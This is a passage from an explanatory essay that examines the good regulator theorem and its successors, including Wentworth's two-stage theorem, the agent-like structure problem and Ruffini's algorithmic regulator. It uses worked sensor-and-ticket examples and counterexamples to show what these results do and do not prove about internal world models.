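|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Recent positions and actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, positions only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
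| No memory, given the domain | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, given the domain | 0.78 | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier was right 48% of the time for every agent that wasn't given the domain's name, which is no better than guessing. After the agents had tried an arm and returned, the classifier was almost always right for those with memory. The agent with no memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always committing to an arm, because it often hesitated at the fork or went back down the corridor until time ran out.

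These results illustrate the bottleneck theorem but don't test its numerical bound. The theorem compares each agent with one that knows the domain from the start, and such an agent would visit the fork only once. On that first visit, the other agents' memories cannot differ between domains, so none of them can meet the theorem's limit on the shortfall. The separation in memory appears on later visits, which the best policy would never make.

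The classifier's success is also less surprising for the agent that sees its recent positions and actions, since its input already shows how the controls work. Yamin and colleagues report no intervention on memory. A direct test would be to copy an agent's memory from the swapped domain into the normal one, just after the agent returned to the fork, and see whether the agent then took the wrong arm.

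## From stored information to internal structure

A system can store everything a posterior contains and still have nothing inside it that looks like a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth says that making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables, parameters or structure from information about them. He distinguishes between a regulator that is merely equivalent to one that uses a model and a regulator that must use a model itself, and he presents the two-stage theorem as a result about the latter. But the proof only establishes which observations the memory M distinguishes.

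### The memory groups observations without holding their probabilities

paulom, whose ordering of memories extends Wentworth's result, objects to the statement that M stores exactly the posterior. M fixes only which observations belong together, and systems with different posteriors can share the same best memory.

Suppose the three sensors are right 70% of the time instead of 80%. Each alarm now multiplies the odds of a fault by 7/3 instead of 4. The eight readings still fall into the same four groups, but the posteriors change, and so does the value of a ticket priced at 0.25.

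| Alarms | Posterior, sensors right 80% of the time | At a price of 0.25 | Posterior, sensors right 70% of the time | At a price of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | refuse | 0.073 | refuse |
| 1 | 0.2 | refuse | 0.3 | buy |
| 2 | 0.8 | buy | 0.7 | buy |
| 3 | 0.985 | buy | 0.927 | buy |

A regulator that counts alarms has the same memory M with either set of sensors. A count of one means a 0.2 probability of a fault with one set and 0.3 with the other, but M doesn't record which set is in use. The memory would be the same even with sensors that were right only 20% of the time, although one alarm would then mean a probability of 0.8, because alarms would be evidence against a fault.

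The numbers are in the rule that turns M and Y into an action, and they can be built into it before any observation arrives. From this, paulom concludes that the regulator as a whole must encode the posterior, but M alone need not.

Even this conclusion needs more goals than the two-stage theorem does. At the original prices of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the best decisions are identical for the two sets of sensors, because the new posteriors of 0.073, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.927 lie on the same side of each price as the old ones. We can then infer from the whole regulator only that the probability after one alarm is between 0.1 and 0.5. paulom considers an agent that can act optimally for every goal defined on states and actions. For tickets, that would require prices arbitrarily close together. Wentworth's richness condition requires only enough games to separate the posteriors that occur, which is not enough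 to determine their values.

The disagreement is partly about what "store" means, because anyone who knows the prior and the sensors' accuracy can translate each value of M into a probability. paulom argues that M does not itself contain this translation.

The gap narrows when the quality of the evidence varies. Suppose X also includes whether the regulator's sensors are right 70% or 80% of the time. If some prices fall between each pair of neighbouring posteriors, M must keep all eight posteriors apart, including 0.2 and 0.3. A minimal memory may also have to merge observations that look different. Three alarms from sensors that are right 80% of the time give odds of 64 to 1, and so do two alarms and a silence from sensors that are right 64 times out of 65. To give both the same value, whatever computes M must get the same result as Bayes' theorem, although the values it writes down are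 still arbitrary labels.

### A counter and a table

The ticket regulator could be a mechanical counter that advances at each alarm, plus a card with three rules: pay 0.1 after at least one alarm, pay 0.5 after at least two, and pay 0.9 only after three. This device never calculates a probability, yet it meets all four of Wentworth's conditions. It decides optimally, stores what it needs until the price arrives, uses the smallest possible memory, and faces a rich set of games.

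Its designer need not calculate one either. The card summarises twelve decisions, one for each combination of a count and a price. The designer could make each decision by trying both options many times and keeping the one that earned more.

The regulator does not even have to count. One table could give each of the eight readings one of four arbitrary labels, and a second could list the decision for each label and price. Wentworth acknowledges in the proof that optimal regulators can differ internally while computing the same function.

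Tables become impractical as problems grow. Thirty sensors have about a billion possible readings, and the first table would need a row for each, while a counter would need only 31 values. Wentworth's theorem considers the size of the memory but not the size of the table. A limit on the size of the whole regulator would exclude the table. It would favour the counter over a device that calculates posteriors, because counting is simpler when the sensors are identical. Explicit calculation is more likely to be favoured when priors, accuracies and prices all vary, since one formula then covers cases that a table must list separately.

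Virgo and colleagues note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In their theorem, the model is something an observer can attribute to a successful regulator. This description fits the counter, since an observer who knows the sensors can read a count of two as a belief of 0.8, though nothing in the counter itself makes this the right reading.

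### Parts of the memory and parts of the system

Conant and Ashby wrote that a good regulator must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. The two-stage theorem establishes a correspondence only between memory values and posteriors. It does not show that the regulator reconstructs the system's structure, which Wentworth says is part of what people usually do when they make a model.

Suppose the regulator looks after two independent machines, each with its own three sensors, and people may offer it tickets on either one at the usual three prices. The sixteen possible pairs of counts give sixteen different posteriors, so the minimal memory has sixteen values and an entropy of 4.00 bits. The regulator could keep one counter for each machine, or it could number the sixteen pairs in a random order and store the number of the pair it observed. Both memories satisfy the theorem and take up the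 same space, but in the second, no single digit records the count for either machine.

The difference would matter if more readings arrived later. A new alarm on the first machine changes only one of the two counters, but with scrambled numbers the regulator would need a table showing how each of the sixteen values changes. Ease of updating and learning therefore gives reasons to expect a memory to mirror the system's parts, but the theorem leaves these out. The transformers that represented beliefs about independent processes separately suggest that training favors memories that are easier to update and learn.

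### One memory, and no charge for computation

In Wentworth's diagram, everything the regulator uses from X must pass through a single memory, but a real regulator may store information in several places. Suppose one device records the majority vote of three sensors and another records only whether all three agreed. Together they determine the number of alarms. The second device alone carries no information about the machine's condition, since agreement is equally likely whether the machine is faulty or sound. Someone who examined only that device would think it irrelevant, but the regulator needs it to decide about tickets at 0.1 and 0.9.

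A regulator doesn't need to summarise the original readings in advance if it can still access them after it learns the price, much as a transformer can access earlier text.

The theorem also assumes unlimited computation. Suppose a machine's serial number is the product of two large primes, and the machine is faulty if the smaller prime ends in 3. The serial number determines whether the machine is faulty, so the posterior is always 0 or 1 and the minimal memory holds at most one bit. To compute that bit, the regulator must factor every serial number it sees, which could take an enormous calculation. If computation were limited, the regulator would do better to store the serial number and factor it only when an offer justified the effort. Its memory would then be far from minimal and would not contain the posterior until the regulator factored the number.

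### What the assumed memory adds

In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood objects that the 1970 theorem, Wentworth's one-goal version and his own version describe only behaviour. He does not apply this objection to the two-stage theorem, which constrains something inside the regulator, M.

X can affect the output only through M, so the regulator must use the distinctions it stores. Replacing the memory of one alarm with the memory of two would make the regulator buy at 0.5 instead of refusing. In the experiments on trained networks, by contrast, the activations sometimes contained a posterior that had no effect on the predictions.

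But the diagram already includes the memory, and the proof only shows what that memory must contain. If we treat the part that turns X into M as a separate device, the theorem determines which inputs must give the same output, but not how the device works. The same is true of the part that turns M and Y into an action. The two-stage theorem therefore constrains only the behaviour of each part, just as the earlier theorems constrained only the behaviour of the whole regulator.

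### The agent-like structure problem

Removing the assumption about parts leads to the harder question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one. This is known as the agent-like structure problem. *Agent structure problem*, a short account of the idea, describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture". According to that account, Scott Garrabrant wrote about it in 2019, and it became better known when Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty for progress.

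Wentworth's version, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), concerns systems that steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states. He hopes to show that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process. The world model should be a separate subsystem, a data structure that the rest of the system can reach only through a definite interface. A commenter asked why the two-stage theorem doesn't already solve the problem. One answer is that the theorem assumes the separate memory that a solution would have to derive. It also leaves the format of that memory open and doesn't cover search.

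Another commenter, Alex Flint, described an agent that never stores a world model. It starts with a plan and repeatedly samples possible worlds. For each world, it adjusts the plan in the direction that would help in that world, by an amount that depends on how well the world fits the evidence.

The machine example shows how this works. Suppose two sensors have raised alarms and someone offers a ticket at price y. The agent picks "faulty" or "sound" at random, with equal probability, and weights its pick by the probability of the readings, which is 0.128 for a faulty machine and 0.032 for a sound one. It then changes its inclination to buy by that weight times the profit, which is 1 − y or −y. The average change is

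½ [0.128(1 − y) − 0.032y] = 0.08(0.8 − y).

The inclination rises whenever the price is below the posterior, 0.8. The agent therefore makes the Bayesian decision, although 0.8 never appears in its memory.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that every competent agent contains a stored model of the world. It doesn't contradict the two-stage theorem, because the agent still has access to the readings while it adjusts its plan. If the price arrived after the readings were no longer available, the agent would have to store the number of alarms, or something equivalent, to calculate the weights.

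Flint expects such an agent to need more computation in general, and would be interested in a proof that the most efficient agents must separate modelling from planning. In another of his examples, a computer sends out simple robots each day, keeps the designs that gathered the most of some resource, and builds more like them. It is hard to locate a world model in this process. If the computer instead learns to predict how well each design will do, and searches for the design with the best prediction, the model is easy to find. Flint presents the second method as a way to speed up the first. If that is right, the pressure towards explicit models comes from the need to save computation, which Wentworth's theorem does not take into account.

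*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sketches a possible theorem about how much agent structure policies must have if they perform well enough across a class of environments. It provisionally defines agent structure as a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values.

The environments have to be varied, because a narrow task can have a shortcut. For example, a policy can exit any maze without loops by following the left-hand wall, so it doesn't need a map. Varied environments play the same role here as a rich set of goals does in the two-stage theorem.

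Lookup tables are the other problem, because a table could produce the same actions as any policy that performs well. The proposed remedy is to limit the length of the policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so it grows exponentially with time. A short policy with the same behaviour must exploit some regularity. The limit can't be so strict that it also excludes real agents. Another option is to test policies in environments for which a given table has no rows.

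The ticket regulator shows why a length limit may not be enough. The limit rules out the table but not the counter, which is short and optimal but contains no explicit model. The project's members hope that more varied environments and longer runs would rule out such devices too, but they haven't defined performance or agent structure precisely enough to state a conjecture. They also accept that the answer may be negative, and that some policies may perform perfectly without agent structure.

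### Information shared between two programs

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) instead models the world W and the regulator R as computer programs, without assuming a memory or any other internal part. The programs exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, and W produces a binary string x.

Ruffini measures complexity by K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity, while a typical random string has a complexity close to its own length. Two programs share information if describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately:

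J(W : R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R).

Ruffini says that a regulator contains a model of the world if this quantity is positive, beyond a small margin of error. The regulator is good if the output is simpler with it switched on than with it switched off. The gap is

Δ = K(output with R off) − K(output with R on).

Every pair of programs gets a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of its shortest joint description. Ruffini's main theorem says that after one observes the output x, the probability of any particular pair is at most

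C × 2^(J(W : R) − Δ),

where C is a constant.

The proof starts from the posterior probability of a pair, which is roughly 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)), where K(W, R) equals K(W) + K(R) − J(W : R). The world's program is enough to reproduce the output with the regulator off, so K(W) can't be much smaller than that output's complexity. Substituting this bound makes the exponent at most J(W : R) − Δ − K(R), plus a constant, and dropping K(R) gives the theorem.

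Ruffini concludes that when the gap is large, the regulator very probably shares almost Δ bits with the world. This doesn't follow, because the theorem limits the probability of each pair separately and there can be very many pairs.

Suppose a machine prints a fixed string of 1,000 random binary digits unless the regulator sends a 1 at the first step, in which case it prints 1,000 zeros. The regulator sends a 1. The gap is close to 1,000 bits, but the regulator's program is only a few bits long, so it can't share more than a few bits of information with anything. Ruffini's theorem gives this machine and regulator a probability of around 2^(−1000). But there are 2^1000 such machines, one for each string. Describing one takes about 1,000 bits for the string and a fixed number c for everything else, so together they have a prior probability of about 2^(−c). This total doesn't shrink as the strings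 get longer, and observing the zeros can only raise it.

The mistake seems to be in an appendix, which states that the total probability of the programs that print x halves with each extra bit of length. The algebra there gives only a constant bound for each length.

The conclusion does hold for some kinds of influence. Suppose the machine compares each of its digits with one from the regulator and outputs 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. To produce only zeros, the regulator must supply the same 1,000 digits as the machine. If it can't read them in advance, its program must contain them, so the two programs share about 1,000 bits. The regulator wouldn't need this information if it could set the output to zero directly. Ruffini proves a general version for cases in which one can work out the regulator's program from the world's program and the output.

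Touchette and Lloyd's inequality handles the mute button correctly. They compare a regulator with the best blind regulator, which could also send a 1, so muting doesn't count in the regulator's favor. Ruffini compares it with a regulator that does nothing. The difference matters because the journal version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), proposes detecting agents by trying different boundaries between a candidate and its surroundings and choosing those with the largest gap. A mute button could score very well on that test.

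Ruffini says that the result is not about structure, even where the two programs share information. J is a single number, so it doesn't show which parts of the programs agree or whether the regulator uses the information they share. For example, the programs could share a long passage of text that plays no part in the regulation. Ruffini also describes the regulator as acting as if it had an objective and a planner, but the planner is the regulator's mapping from histories to actions, which every deterministic regulator has.

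Ruffini contrasts his theorem with the internal model principle from control theory, which does have a structural conclusion. In its classical form, the principle applies to linear systems whose laws don't change over time. If a controller must cancel a certain class of disturbances exactly, even when the system differs slightly from its specification, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. To cancel a constant disturbance it needs an integrator, a component that adds up past errors, and to cancel a steady oscillation it needs an oscillator of the same frequency. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator, and the temperature keeps cycling around its target instead of settling. By Ruffini's definition, the same thermostat does contain a very compressed model, because its program reflects the facts that heating warms the room and that the room responds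 slowly.
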